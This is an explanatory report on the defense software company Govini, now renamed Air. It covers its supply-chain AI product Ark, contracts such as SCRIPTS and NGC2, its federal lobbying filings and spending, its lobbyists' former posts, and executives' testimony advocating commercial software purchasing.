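# Govini's lobbying and advocacy on defense acquisition reform and military AI

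## What is Govini, and what does it stand to gain from changes in how the Pentagon buys?

Govini is a software company in Arlington, Virginia. It sells the Pentagon and other federal agencies software that uses artificial intelligence to analyze suppliers, spare parts, inventory and maintenance, and it lobbies Congress on how the government buys such software. All of its recurring revenue comes from federal customers, according to Virginia Business' *Arlington defense tech firm reaches unicorn status* (2025), so changes in federal purchasing law affect its market.

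The company, legally named Poplicus Incorporated, started on the West Coast in 2011 and moved to Arlington in early 2016. Its trade name was Govini until 16 June 2026, when the name was retired by Tara Murphy Dougherty, the chief executive, who earlier worked at the data-analysis company Palantir and in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Her essay *$700 Million a Day is Spent on Readiness* (2026) announced the new name, Air, and argued that the military gets too little readiness for its money. The company presented the name that week at an industry summit in Detroit (Air, *Reindustrialize 2026*, 2026). Existing customers of Ark, the main product, kept the same software on the same terms, though newer contracts call the platform Air Enterprise Readiness. Air's *Lobbying Registration*, signed in July 2026, lists all three company names on one line.

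### What Ark does with data

Defense acquisition is the process by which the Pentagon sets requirements for, develops, buys and supports equipment, software and services. Ark is a suite of applications for the people who run that process. Bain Capital's *Defense Tech Unicorn Govini Surpasses $100 Million ARR Milestone* (2025) lists six areas the suite covers: supply chain, science and technology, production, logistics, modernization, and sustainment (keeping equipment working once it is in service). The applications all draw on a single knowledge graph, the National Security Knowledge Graph, which is a store of records on things such as companies, parts and contracts, linked by how they relate to each other. A user can trace an aircraft to the maker of one of its valves, and then to that maker's owners.

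The records come from commercial and government sources. Jeffrey "Jeb" Nadaner, Govini's head of government relations, previously worked at Lockheed Martin and as deputy assistant secretary of defense for industrial policy. In SiliconANGLE's *Govini applies AI to solve public sector defense acquisition pain points* (2024), he listed data on parts, companies, shipping, insurance and the people involved in acquisition. He said Govini can sometimes use these data to tell when a part leaves Shenzhen, lands at Long Beach and reaches Dayton, Ohio, where it enters the defense supply chain. Sacra's *Govini*, a profile for investors, also lists federal contract histories, patent filings and venture capital rounds, and notes that a program office can load its own sensitive data into the same structure.

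Defense One's *Defense tech has a new unicorn* (2025) includes an example of a supplier query that Murphy Dougherty gave reporters. Ark detected a spike in the financial risk of a company that made a critical part for a Navy program. The company was a sub-tier supplier, meaning it sold to other contractors rather than to the Navy. A Navy user warned the program's leaders, who told the prime contractor, the firm that holds the main contract. The prime contractor had not known about the risk, and the Navy told it to find a second source for the part. Six months later the supplier fired its chief executive, and at twelve months it declared bankruptcy, without harm to the program.

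The story shows what a good result looks like and how much of the work people did after the alert. It is weak evidence of Ark's accuracy because it comes from the seller and doesn't identify the supplier or the program. A single correct alert also doesn't show how many sound companies Ark flags.

A simpler use is finding parts for the E-3, an aging Air Force radar plane that a single missing part can ground. Staff use the software to search several data systems at once, including the Defense Logistics Agency's inventory, for the part or an acceptable substitute. In *Close the Readiness Gap*, on its website, Govini claims that the software cuts the time it takes to identify a part by 99.6 percent and that grounded aircraft return to service within 72 hours. It also claims to have cut the time it takes to vet a vendor at the Defense Contract Management Agency from 120 hours to under 24. Govini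 publishes these marketing figures without explaining how it calculated them.

### Logistics software and weapons software

The AI in these examples matches records, scores risks and forecasts shortages. It does not identify targets or steer weapons, so the usual debate about military AI, over how far a machine may take part in a decision to kill, does not directly apply. The important questions about Ark are whether its forecasts are right, who controls the data, and what the government pays.

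Some of Govini's newer work is nonetheless close to combat. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's program to replace the systems commanders use to direct their units. Govini is on the team, led by the weapons company Anduril, that built a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division. Murphy Dougherty told Defense One that the division used Ark to track ammunition as it was fired, and that the software then forecast further demand and calculated resupply. By June 2026, Ark was also handling casualty reports, medical evacuations and personnel replacements, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Air to Continue Supporting Army’s NGC2 Initiative*.

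In October 2026 the Pentagon gave the company a contract for this work worth up to $200 million over five years, beginning with the Army's I Corps. Edwards (2026), in *Air Books $200M DOW Contract for Army NGC2*, reports that one aim is to shorten "sensor-to-shooter-to-sustainer timelines", a phrase that puts resupply in the same chain as finding and firing on an enemy. A bad forecast could leave a unit short of shells, even though the software would not have chosen any target.

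Govini also works on supply chains for nuclear forces. It has supported the Minuteman III, the country's only land-based intercontinental missile, since 2022. A $31 million contract that runs to June 2029 covers parts that manufacturers may stop making, as well as purchasing for the planned successor, Sentinel, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Air Wins Department of War Contract for ICBM Supply Chain Oversight Support*. The Navy uses Ark to look for weak suppliers in the nuclear submarine industry, according to Defense Daily's *Govini Tapped For Navy Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base Software*. Govini also has customers in the intelligence agencies and in civilian departments that do national security work. One of its vice presidents is responsible for these customers, according to Host (2026), *Air VP Chad Duffield on OSINT, AI, Software, Data*.

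### Sales, investment and SCRIPTS

In October 2025 the investment firm Bain Capital put $150 million into Govini. Virginia Business reported that the deal valued Govini at $1.25 billion and that the company had previously raised a total of $30 million. The company had about 300 employees, twice as many as a year earlier.

At the same time, Govini announced that its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million. That measure is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force at one moment, so it can exceed the money a growing company has collected. Defense One reported the same $100 million as revenue for fiscal 2025. Sacra estimates that annual recurring revenue was $58 million at the end of 2024, which would mean growth of about 70 percent in under a year.

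A much larger number, $919 million, often appears beside Govini's name. It is for SCRIPTS (Supply Chain Risk Illumination Professional Tools and Services), an agreement through which federal agencies can buy software that checks suppliers for financial trouble, foreign ownership and weak cybersecurity. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, set it up for the Pentagon's acquisition office and received 23 offers. Nine companies hold places on the agreement: Convergent Solutions, Carahsoft, Deloitte Consulting, Fortress Government Solutions, IBM, iWorks, Knexus Research, Markesman and Poplicus, which is Govini (Edwards, 2025).

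SCRIPTS is a blanket purchase agreement, which fixes terms and prices in advance, and a supplier earns money only when an agency places an order. The solicitation, which HigherGov reproduces, gave an estimated value of $919,733,820 over ten years, the last five of which depend on an option that the government may decline. That figure is best read as a ceiling on what all agencies together might spend with all nine holders. If the government spent the full amount and divided it equally, Govini would receive about $102 million over the decade, roughly what it now sells in a single year, but it isn't guaranteed any share. Govini also faces competitors beyond the other eight holders, because Carahsoft is a reseller. The rival firm interos.ai announced in *interos.ai Chosen for $919 Million GSA’s SCRIPTS Contract* that agencies could buy its platform through Carahsoft's place on the agreement.

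Accounts of Govini often overstate what it won with SCRIPTS. Virginia Business called SCRIPTS the company's largest contract, and Sacra treated the whole agreement as Govini's own. The trade press was more careful at the time, and Defense Daily's *Govini Nabs Spot On $919 Million Supply Chain Risk Awareness Contract* described a position on a "potential" contract. Govini's place on the contract lets an office that wants Ark order it under terms the government has already negotiated, provided the office has money and permission to spend it.

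### How Congress permits and pays for a purchase

Congress authorizes defense programs and funds them in separate laws. The annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets defense policy. It creates and continues programs, sets rules for running them, and recommends funding levels. The fiscal 2025 version contained 794 pages of policy provisions and funding authorizations totaling $883.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), but it gave the Pentagon no authority to spend any of that money. In a companion primer, the Congressional Research Service describes the NDAA as a fairly reliable guide to what Congress will later fund, and companies lobby on it partly for that reason.

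The authority to spend comes from defense appropriations, which Congress also passes each year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft from November, opens with "the following sums are appropriated" and lists them to the nearest thousand dollars, beginning with $56,052,343,000 for Army personnel. A company could get a provision into the NDAA directing the Pentagon to adopt supply chain software and still sell nothing, because no appropriation paid for it.

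Congress seldom finishes its appropriations before the fiscal year begins on 1 October. Instead, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at about the previous year's level. Hadley (2026) reports in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* that fiscal 2027 would be the 38th year in 50 that the Pentagon has started under a continuing resolution. The current one runs to 11 December 2026 and holds the department to $838.5 billion, against a request of $1.5 trillion. Continuing resolutions also typically bar new programs.

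Stopgap funding is a nuisance for an established supplier, but a company selling something new has more to lose because the funding is based on the previous year's budget, which may have included nothing for its product. An office that already pays for Ark can usually renew, but one that planned to start a program around it in October may have to wait until Congress acts. Meanwhile, Govini goes on paying the engineers and salespeople it hired in expectation of the order. Even large programs can be severely affected. Congress had funded most of the F-15EX fighter's 2026 purchases through a separate law, so the stopgap left the program with $115 million at the start of the year, less than 5 percent of what the Air Force had requested.

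The commercial preference, in section 3453 of title 10 of the US Code, requires officials, "to the maximum extent practicable", to describe a need by function, performance or essential physical characteristics, so that companies with existing products can compete. If no commercial product is suitable, they should look for other existing items before paying for something new. Officials must also research the market. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §3453* says that under the current text, a senior acquisition executive must sign a memo confirming that no suitable commercial item exists before an agency buys a non-commercial one. The NDAA for fiscal 2026 extended the preference to prime contractors and subcontractors, according to the law firm Wiley in *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition*.

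### Which changes would raise demand for Ark

A maintenance command that wants to know which spare parts will run short next year can hire a contractor to build a forecasting tool, ask the military's own programmers to build one, or buy subscriptions to a product such as Ark.

A stronger commercial preference pushes the command toward the subscription. Ark is excluded before the competition starts if the command writes its requirement as a design, with a particular architecture and code that the government will own, but it can compete if the command has to write "forecast shortages twelve months ahead". The signed memo adds to the pressure, because a named executive must answer for the decision to build. The government has in effect accepted that this kind of product counts as commercial even if all its customers are federal, since GSA's *Fortifying the supply chain* describes SCRIPTS as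 a route to "commercial tools and services". Palantir, which Sacra considers Govini's most direct competitor, has an Army agreement worth up to $10 billion and also gains from the rule.

The preference doesn't help Govini sell to a command with no software budget, so the company also stands to gain from appropriations for data and software. Sacra cites a Navy contract of $12.15 million for 81 Ark seats, or about $150,000 per user per year. At that price, an extra $15 million in a command's software budget would pay for 100 more users, if the command chose Ark over a rival. On-time appropriations would also help by letting new customers start in October.

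The third change is less development by the government itself. The Air Force's 309th Software Engineering Group has its own system, Torque, for scheduling aircraft and personnel, tracking fleet inventory and forecasting, as described in Military Embedded Systems' *U.S. Air Force engages Rise8 to support readiness, supply-chain initiative*. Some of these functions overlap with Ark's. Private companies such as Rise8 also earn money from government systems, but they are paid for labor on a product that the government controls, whereas Govini charges for access to its own product. A rule that steered the Air Force from paying for labor to paying for access would open a large market to Govini. At the Navy's price and before any discount, the Air Force would owe $150 million a year for every thousand users.

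## Who lobbies for Govini, on what, and for how much?

Govini lobbies through its own staff, and at least five outside firms have worked for it or registered to do so. Their filings mostly concern the yearly defense policy and spending bills and what Govini calls "supply chain data and technology integration". The known sums are small for a company with $100 million in yearly subscriptions. Govini reported spending $100,000 in one quarter of 2024, and one outside firm reported earning $60,000 from it in early 2026. Govini registered its own lobbyists fourteen quarters before the autumn of 2026, so these two figures are far from a total.

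### What a lobbying report must contain

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires lobbyists to register with the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House and to report every quarter. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the system for Congress each year, and its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) explains the registration thresholds. An outside firm must register a client if it expects more than $3,500 from that client in a quarter for lobbying. A company with its own lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter.

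A person counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 percent of their work for that client on lobbying over three months. A chief executive could therefore meet several senators in a quarter without being listed, if running the company takes up more than 80 percent of her work.

Each quarterly report lists the client, the lobbyists, a general issue code such as "DEF" for defense, the institutions contacted, and the income or expenses. Filers describe the specific issues in their own words, and many do so broadly. They round sums above $5,000 to the nearest $10,000, so a reported $60,000 can be anything from $55,000 to $65,000. They can list the "House of Representatives" without naming the members or staff they met. They also don't have to disclose whether they supported a bill, opposed it or wanted it amended. Some do so voluntarily, such as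 one filer that told the U.S. Senate about a letter supporting H.R. 3357, a bill on companies with several classes of shares.

The law's definition of a lobbying contact excludes testimony to a congressional committee and public speeches and articles. It also excludes a sales pitch to a colonel who runs a program office, because in the armed forces the law covers only contacts with generals and admirals. Govini's lobbying reports therefore don't include its public advocacy or most of its ordinary selling.

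GAO checked whether filers could document what they reported, using a random sample of 101 quarterly lobbying reports from mid-2024 to mid-2025. It estimated that filers could document the money in 94 percent of reports but the full list of lobbyists in only 80 percent, so the dollar figures in a lobbying report are somewhat more trustworthy than the names. Lobbyists corrected nine of the 101 reports after GAO contacted them.

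Adding a company's lobbying report to its outside firm's report counts the firm's fee twice. According to the Public Affairs Council (2026), an association for corporate lobbyists, a company's own total includes pay and overhead for staff who lobby, fees to outside consultants, coalition dues, the lobbying share of trade association dues, travel and entertainment. The outside firm reports the same fee as income, because each filer of the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* completes either the income line or the expenses line. If Govini spent $90,000 on its own lobbyists in a quarter and paid an outside firm $60,000, its report should show $150,000, and adding the firm's report would give $210,000.

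### The engagements in order

The earliest engagement appears in *Lobbying by Poplicus Incorporated d/b/a Govini*, a page in ProPublica's database of federal filings. The page lists fifteen bills. Two are the House and Senate versions of the DATA Act of 2013, which dealt with publishing federal spending data. The other thirteen date from 2021 or later. Nine of those are yearly defense policy or government spending bills, the last for fiscal 2024, and four concern supply chains and industrial competition. The database lists one of these four, H.R. 4346, as the "Supreme Court Security Funding Act," but it became the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor factories.

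The firm's lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress and the Pentagon, and in some quarters also civilian agencies, including the General Services Administration, the Department of Commerce and the Environmental Protection Agency. ProPublica doesn't name the firm, but it was probably K&L Gates, a law firm with a lobbying practice in Washington. K&L Gates' *Government Experience*, a list of its staff who have worked in government, includes W. Dennis Stephens, one of the sixteen lobbyists on the account. Some doubt remains because this is a single match and lobbyists change firms.

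Two registrations followed in the spring of 2023. Hamilton American, a company in Potomac, Maryland, took on Govini as a client from 1 April, and the U.S. Senate's client record lists Jeffrey Nadaner as the contact. Nadaner, now Govini's head of government relations, is also the contact for Govini's own registration, which the Senate dates to 2 June. A second ProPublica page titled *Lobbying by Poplicus Incorporated d/b/a Govini* shows Nadaner lobbying on the House and Senate versions of the fiscal 2024 NDAA. That work could belong to either registration.

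Another outside firm registered to lobby on defense appropriations and the NDAA. Its lobbyists were Maria Bowie, Bryan Maxwell and Aarzu Maknojia, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Poplicus Inc. d/b/a Govini*. The page shows third-quarter, fourth-quarter and first-quarter reports without giving the years. The lobbyists contacted the Senate and the Pentagon in the third and fourth quarters. The first-quarter entry lists no agency or issue.

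This firm was almost certainly Strategic Marketing Innovations, a federal relations firm in Washington. Its early 2025 report to the U.S. Senate (2025) for a maker of military apparel lists both Bowie and Maxwell and describes their former posts in the same words as on the Govini account. Maxwell joined the firm in February 2021, so his work there for Govini came later.

Govini's two newest lobbying firms have ties to President Trump's circle. Marble Arch has represented Govini since 24 November 2025, according to the U.S. Senate. Its lobbyist on the account, Emma Doyle, was principal deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House. Checkmate Government Relations, of Winston-Salem, North Carolina, registered Govini as a client effective 22 April 2026, according to its Senate client record. The news site Sludge (2026) counts Checkmate among six lobbying firms led by Trump fundraisers or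 former staffers.

Bloomberg Government's *Top Lobbying Firms* reports that Checkmate's federal lobbying revenue rose by 31,638 percent in 2025. That is more than 300-fold, so the firm must have had almost no federal business the year before. Govini was thus one of many companies hiring lobbyists with access to the new administration. The filings don't give Govini's reasons, and the dates alone don't establish them.

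### How much Govini has spent

The table starts in spring 2023. "Unknown" means the amount is missing, not that Govini spent nothing. Bowie and Maxwell's work is not in the table because their reports have no year.

| Quarter | Govini's own reported expenses | Outside firms' reported income from Govini |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | Unknown (registered 2 June) | Hamilton American (from 1 April): unknown |
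| Q3 2023 to Q1 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Q2 2024 | $100,000 | Unknown |
| Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Q4 2025 | Unknown | Marble Arch (from 24 November): unknown |
| Q1 2026 | Unknown | Marble Arch: $60,000 |
| Q2 2026 | Unknown | Marble Arch: unknown; Checkmate (from 22 April): unknown |
| Q3 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Q4 2026 | Due 20 January 2027 | Due 20 January 2027 |

The first sum is Govini's entire lobbying expense for a quarter, including any outside fees, and the second is one firm's fee. It is therefore unknown whether Govini's spending rose or fell between 2024 and 2026. It has clearly hired more people, but the costs of Checkmate and the larger in-house team are missing.

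Still, $100,000 is less than the roughly $150,000 the Navy pays per Ark user per year. If Govini had spent $100,000 in every quarter of 2024, the $400,000 total would have been about 0.7 percent of Sacra's estimate of its annual recurring revenue at the end of that year. Revenue from three new users could cover that total, before the cost of serving them.

For the last quarter of 2025, Marble Arch reported to the U.S. Senate (2026) the same $60,000 from ServiceNow, a far larger company that sells general business software. Doyle was the lobbyist on both accounts. The sum may be the firm's usual fee, in which case it is weak evidence of how important the work was to Govini. The ServiceNow figure also doesn't show how Govini's total compares with that of Palantir or any other defense software company, since a large company may pay many firms as well as its own staff.

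### The two reports with known sums

Nadaner filed Govini's own lobbying report for April to June 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024). It lists him as the only lobbyist and the House as the only institution lobbied. Govini reported $100,000 in lobbying expenses, using the definition in the Lobbying Disclosure Act; filers may instead use definitions from tax law, which can include other activity. The form doesn't divide the total by issue, and Nadaner listed everything under the single code for defense.

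Nadaner described the issues in four parts. The first is technology competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party, for which he named no bill or agency. The second is the fiscal 2025 NDAA, the only bill in the report, together with "supply chain data and technology integration". That phrase is the closest the report comes to describing Ark, but he didn't cite a section of the bill or propose any wording.

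The third part, "continuing resolutions and appropriations", doesn't show what Nadaner asked for. He may have argued against stopgap funding, which Govini has good reason to dislike, but he could also have asked for an exception for one program or for more money in a regular spending bill. The last part, "federal contracting and commercial technology", could include the commercial preference, though the report doesn't mention that law either.

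Nadaner reported contacting only the House that quarter, not the Senate or the Pentagon. One House committee writes the NDAA and another writes the spending bills, and the report doesn't show which he approached.

Doyle's report for January to March 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026) gives even less detail. The issue line reads "Defense acquisitions and supply chain data and technology integration" and names no bill, executive order or program. Doyle contacted the Executive Office of the President, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Office of the Vice President. OMB is part of the Executive Office, so the Executive Office entry could refer to other White House staff or could repeat the OMB entry.

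These offices can help a software seller in ways that Congress can't. OMB assembles the president's budget request, where a new program usually has to win a place before Congress considers it, and oversees purchasing policy across the government. Doyle may have discussed the budget, the purchasing rules, both or something else. The report doesn't list Congress, but it covers only Marble Arch's work, so Govini may still have been lobbying there.

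### Where AI appears in the filings

AI does not appear in the issue line of either quarterly report, in the issues that Bowie and Maxwell's firm listed when it registered, or in the updated registration form that Nadaner signed in July 2026. None of the fifteen bills in the earliest engagement has AI in its title, and no filing names an AI program or a line of AI funding.

Two of the four descriptions of Govini's business mention AI. Govini's own registration describes it as "Defense Technology, Software, Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Commercial Data", and Marble Arch calls its product "artificial intelligence/machine learning defense technology software". The other two are Hamilton American's, "data and analytics for supply chain risk management", and Checkmate's, "commercial defense acquisition software".

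The issue line for Doyle's ServiceNow work includes "artificial intelligence usage throughout the federal government", so she was evidently willing to name AI when a client's lobbying was about it. The Govini report does not mention AI, which suggests that she was lobbying on purchasing and supply chains rather than on AI policy itself. This evidence is modest, since "technology integration" is broad enough to include AI software and an NDAA contains many AI provisions. However, the filings do not support a claim that Govini has lobbied on autonomous weapons or on limits to military AI.

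The July 2026 registration form has the company's new name and new staff, but it still lists the issues as the "FY24 Defense Authorizations and Appropriations Bills", which Congress had dealt with more than two years earlier. Quarterly reports are a much better guide than registrations to what a lobbyist is working on.

### Former government posts

Lobbyists must list certain government jobs they held in the twenty years before they first lobbied for a client. These include paid work for Congress and senior posts in federal agencies. Nadaner was the only lobbyist listed on the 2024 report, but the form Air filed in 2026 adds three colleagues: Robert Wayne Jones, Russel Read and Kathryn Hewitt.

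| Lobbyist | Employer | Former posts as disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Nadaner | Govini | Deputy assistant secretary of defense for industrial policy, and for stability operations and partnership strategy |
| Robert Wayne Jones | Govini | National security adviser to the Republican Policy Committee (2023 to May 2025) and to Senator Rob Portman (2018 to 2022) |
| Russel Read | Govini | Department of Homeland Security/Transportation Security Administration; legislative affairs manager, air programs |
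| Kathryn Hewitt | Govini | Deputy director for nuclear forensics (2023 to 2025) and policy analyst (2023), Office of the Secretary of Defense; public affairs, National Nuclear Security Administration (2020 to 2022) |
| Maria Bowie | Strategic Marketing Innovations (probable) | Deputy chief of staff to Representative Tom Cole; legislative director to Representative Ken Calvert; appropriations associate to both |
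| Bryan Maxwell | Strategic Marketing Innovations (probable) | Senior defense policy adviser to Senator Jeanne Shaheen; earlier posts with Shaheen and two House members |
| Emma Doyle | Marble Arch | Principal deputy White House chief of staff; chief of staff at OMB; deputy chief of staff for policy to the First Lady; acting chief of staff at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau; earlier posts in Congress |

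Several of these jobs were at institutions that the lobbyist later contacted. Doyle lobbied OMB and the White House after holding senior posts in both. Maxwell had worked for a senator who sat on the Armed Services Committee and the defense appropriations subcommittee, and the Govini account he worked on included contacts with the Senate. When Strategic Marketing Innovations (2021) hired him, it pointed out this experience and told "new clients" that they would "benefit from his contacts".

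Bowie's background is in defense spending. Calvert, one of the two House members she worked for, sponsored the fiscal 2024 defense appropriations bill. She was director of government affairs at Leidos, a large defense contractor, when Strategic Marketing Innovations (2020) hired her. The lobbying filings omit that job because the disclosure rule covers only government posts.

The earliest firm had a much larger group of sixteen lobbyists, eleven of whom disclosed former posts. They included James Walsh, a former member of Congress; Andrew Tabler, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for Senate affairs; and Stacy Ettinger, a former senior counsel to Senator Chuck Schumer, who sponsored one of the competition bills on the firm's list. ProPublica combines everyone who appeared on any filing for the account, so the sixteen may not all have worked for Govini at the same time.

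A lobbyist's former posts suggest whom they know and which procedures they understand, but not who agreed to a meeting or what came of it. GAO also estimates that about 22 percent of quarterly reports may not properly disclose these posts. A blank entry can be legitimate, because lobbyists need to list their posts only once for each client. Doyle's late 2025 report for ServiceNow lists no former posts, while her report for Govini a few months later lists six.

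## What have Govini's executives asked for in testimony and in public?

Govini's executives want the Pentagon to buy more commercial software, pay fixed prices for it and stop building its own versions. Murphy Dougherty, the chief executive, has made this case on podcasts, at a policy forum and in an essay. Nadaner, the head of government relations, has made it in an article and before Congress, and he is the only Govini executive known to have testified. Both want the military to use more AI, but they have said very little about how the military should test or control it.

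### Murphy Dougherty's case for data and commercial software

Murphy Dougherty traces her argument to her time in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. In Securing Our Future's *Modernizing Defense Acquisition with Tara Murphy Dougherty*, a podcast from about late 2023, she said that the more attention leaders gave a decision, the less data they had. Program offices around the country held the records, and leaders who wanted to change something had to request them.

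She thinks the Pentagon has since become much better at managing its own data, partly thanks to Palantir, her former employer, but still lacks data from outside. Officials learned from the pandemic that they couldn't assume prime contractors were managing their suppliers, and from the war in Ukraine that they couldn't assume factories could produce as much as they once did. She wants them to have the kind of commercial data Govini sells, covering suppliers' finances, foreign investment in American technology companies, and property purchases near military bases.

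She also argued that the people who run programs do much of their work by hand and so tend to react to problems late, and that better software would let them act early. She therefore said that acquisition did not need a major overhaul, new powers from Congress or another commission with a 600-page report. Many reformers want much bigger changes. Her position suits a company whose product works within the existing rules.

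When the host asked what she would do if she controlled the defense budget for a day, she said she would first enforce the commercial preference by moving money from development projects to products that companies already sell. She said the law already required officials to start with commercial software, but nobody enforced it. She reasoned that an office can't build a duplicate of a commercial product if it has no development money. This is the most concrete request she has made, and it would increase the budgets that Govini's customers use to pay the company.

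She advised start-ups to ignore the large contractors, research grants and incubators and go straight to the official who has the problem, because that official often has some discretionary money in an operations account. A software company can evidently win its first military customers without any change in the law.

In 2024 she joined a forum on "The Defense Reformation", a reform program that Shyam Sankar of Palantir had named and promoted. The other speakers were Mike Gallagher, also of Palantir, and William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. According to Govini, she called cost-plus contracts "the papal indulgences of our system". Under a cost-plus contract the government pays a company's costs plus a fee, so the company has little reason to keep costs down. She wants firm-fixed-price contracts, under which the company pays for any overrun.

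A fixed price is fairly safe for a company that sells a finished product, since it knows what the product costs to supply. A company bidding to build a new kind of aircraft has to guess its costs, and it may lose a lot of money or add a large margin to protect itself. Govini sells subscriptions, so the change she recommends would expose it to little of this risk.

### The readiness essay and its figures

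By June 2026 Murphy Dougherty was arguing that acquisition reform alone would not be enough. In the essay announcing the company's new name, she described a "readiness gap" between what units at the front need and what the organizations behind them deliver. She blames late weapons, parts shortages and slow repairs on one failure of suppliers, agencies, maintainers and program offices to coordinate continuously. One maintainer she met kept a personal list of 900 hard-to-find parts because the maintainer didn't trust the supply chain to deliver them.

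Her remedy is "Enterprise Readiness", which is also the name of the company's platform. The platform uses AI to turn data into tasks and guides staff through them. The essay ends with a section on what the company is asking for, but it names no law, budget line or rule, and the policy request is in effect a request for the company's product.

Murphy Dougherty supports the diagnosis with two statistics but gives no source for either. She writes that major programs once took roughly six years to reach initial operating capability, when the first units can use and maintain a new system, and now take nearly 12. She also writes that the share of Air Force aircraft delayed in depot maintenance rose from 31 to 73 percent in five years.

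The main official source on program length is GAO, which reviews the Pentagon's costliest weapons every year. The averages in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) include programs still in development, so they rely partly on the Pentagon's own forecasts. *Recent Improvements in Acquisition Speed to Initial Operational Capability* (Antón, 2026) covers only the 128 programs that had already reached that milestone, 24 of which had started since 2010.

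| Source | Programs covered | Average years to initial capability |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, June 2024 | Already delivered | 8 planned, 11 actual |
| GAO, June 2025 | Major programs, including unfinished ones | Almost 12 |
| GAO, July 2026 | Major programs, including unfinished ones | Just over 12 |
| Antón, April 2026 | Delivered, started before 2010 | 8.1 |
| Antón, April 2026 | Delivered, started since 2010 | 5.1 |

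The essay's "nearly 12" years matches GAO's 2025 figure, but its "roughly six" matches nothing in the table. GAO's closest comparison is an increase from 8 years to 11. Antón's results even suggest that programs have become faster, but his method favors recent ones because his data end in April 2025. A program that began in early 2018 could appear only if it took about seven years or less. He warns that the newer programs may also be less complex. The Pentagon is clearly slow, but the evidence doesn't establish that the time has doubled.

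The depot figures are accurate. GAO's *Air Force Readiness* (2026) reports that 31 percent of aircraft were late in fiscal 2019 and 73 percent in fiscal 2024, measured against the completion date planners set before each aircraft arrived. The Air Force prefers a revised date that allows for problems found during the work. By that measure, 34 percent were late in 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unplanned Depot Repairs on the Rise, but USAF Metric Undercounts Delays*.

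Murphy Dougherty chose the better measure, because depots can change the revised date after they finish the work. In fiscal 2024 the Oklahoma City depot missed the original date on 85 aircraft, revised the date for all of them and reported no delays.

GAO's explanation of why aircraft are late only partly supports her remedy. Mechanics find unexpected corrosion or cracks in aging aircraft, then wait for parts and for engineers' approval. The depots are also short of some skilled workers, and officials at two of them said private companies offer experienced mechanics hiring bonuses of $25,000 to $50,000. Software such as Ark might shorten the wait for parts, but it wouldn't fix the worker shortage. GAO did find problems with the Air Force's data on delays. The Air Force sorts the causes into vague categories, leaves out unplanned work and doesn't analyze the results across its depots, but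 GAO thinks it could collect the missing data in its existing tracking system.

New weapons are late for other reasons. GAO blames programs that fix their requirements years in advance and start with immature technology, as 18 of the 40 programs that entered a fast-track route between 2018 and 2025 did. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) adds that the budget process rewards offices for committing money quickly. It recommends that the Pentagon copy leading companies by delivering a basic version of a product early and then improving it. Adopting this commercial method doesn't require supply chain software.

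The statistics therefore support Murphy Dougherty's complaint much better than her remedy. To test the remedy, someone would have to compare programs or depots that use Ark with similar ones that don't. She writes that customers manage more than $140 billion in defense programs on Ark, but she doesn't say whether those programs run faster than others.

### Nadaner's two testimonies

On 1 February 2024 Nadaner testified on batteries before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In his written statement, *Building Chinese-Resistant Battery Supply Chains* (2024), he used data from Ark to argue that the United States was focusing on the wrong end of the supply chain. New American factories assemble battery cells and packs, but China dominates earlier steps such as refining lithium, nickel and cobalt and making electrodes, so a battery with an American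 label can still depend on China.

He asked for much higher tariffs on Chinese batteries and on any component originating in China, even if it arrived through a friendly country. He also wanted tax credits for mineral processing, a six-month limit on environmental permitting and an end to private lawsuits against projects. He proposed that the next NDAA set a schedule for moving the Pentagon's battery supply away from sources China could control.

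A tariff or sourcing rule based on a component's ultimate origin works only if someone can trace that origin, and tracing suppliers is Ark's main function. Nadaner didn't draw that connection, and none of these proposals called for the government to buy software.

On 12 March 2024 Nadaner (2024) testified before a House Financial Services subcommittee on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct and finance domestic industry for national defense. His main subject was Title III of the law, which covers grants, purchase commitments and loan guarantees. He supported renewing the law if Congress made seven reforms:

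1. Let the Pentagon keep a capital account to cover possible defaults, so that it can guarantee loans.
2. Bring the administration of Title III closer to Washington. An Air Force laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, handles it now.
3. Require the Title III office to have about ten industrial experts, in fields such as metallurgy and shipbuilding.
4. Apply an existing fast-track process for infrastructure permits to every Title III award.
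5. Let companies spend award money on recruiting and training workers such as machinists and welders.
6. Use commercial software to plan DPA decisions, and restate the commercial preference in the renewed law.
7. Decide on applications within three months, and send rejected applicants a two-page explanation.

On the sixth reform, Nadaner complained that officials were still not using off-the-shelf technology to plan and guide DPA decisions. "Commercially-built defense acquisition software is available today", he told the subcommittee, and it could identify technology and supply chain needs in near real time without massive new investment in government computer systems, or "new starts". He said Congress had created the commercial preference after looking at decades of failed federal IT projects and the better, cheaper results private companies achieved. He asked Congress to restate in the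 renewed DPA that the executive branch must follow this preference and stop trying to build technology that companies already sell.

Govini sells this kind of software. Nadaner's written statement gives his title at the company but doesn't mention Ark or the company's interest in the proposal. His reference to "new starts" also matters to Govini's business, because an office may be able to pay for a subscription from its existing budget even when stopgap funding blocks new programs.

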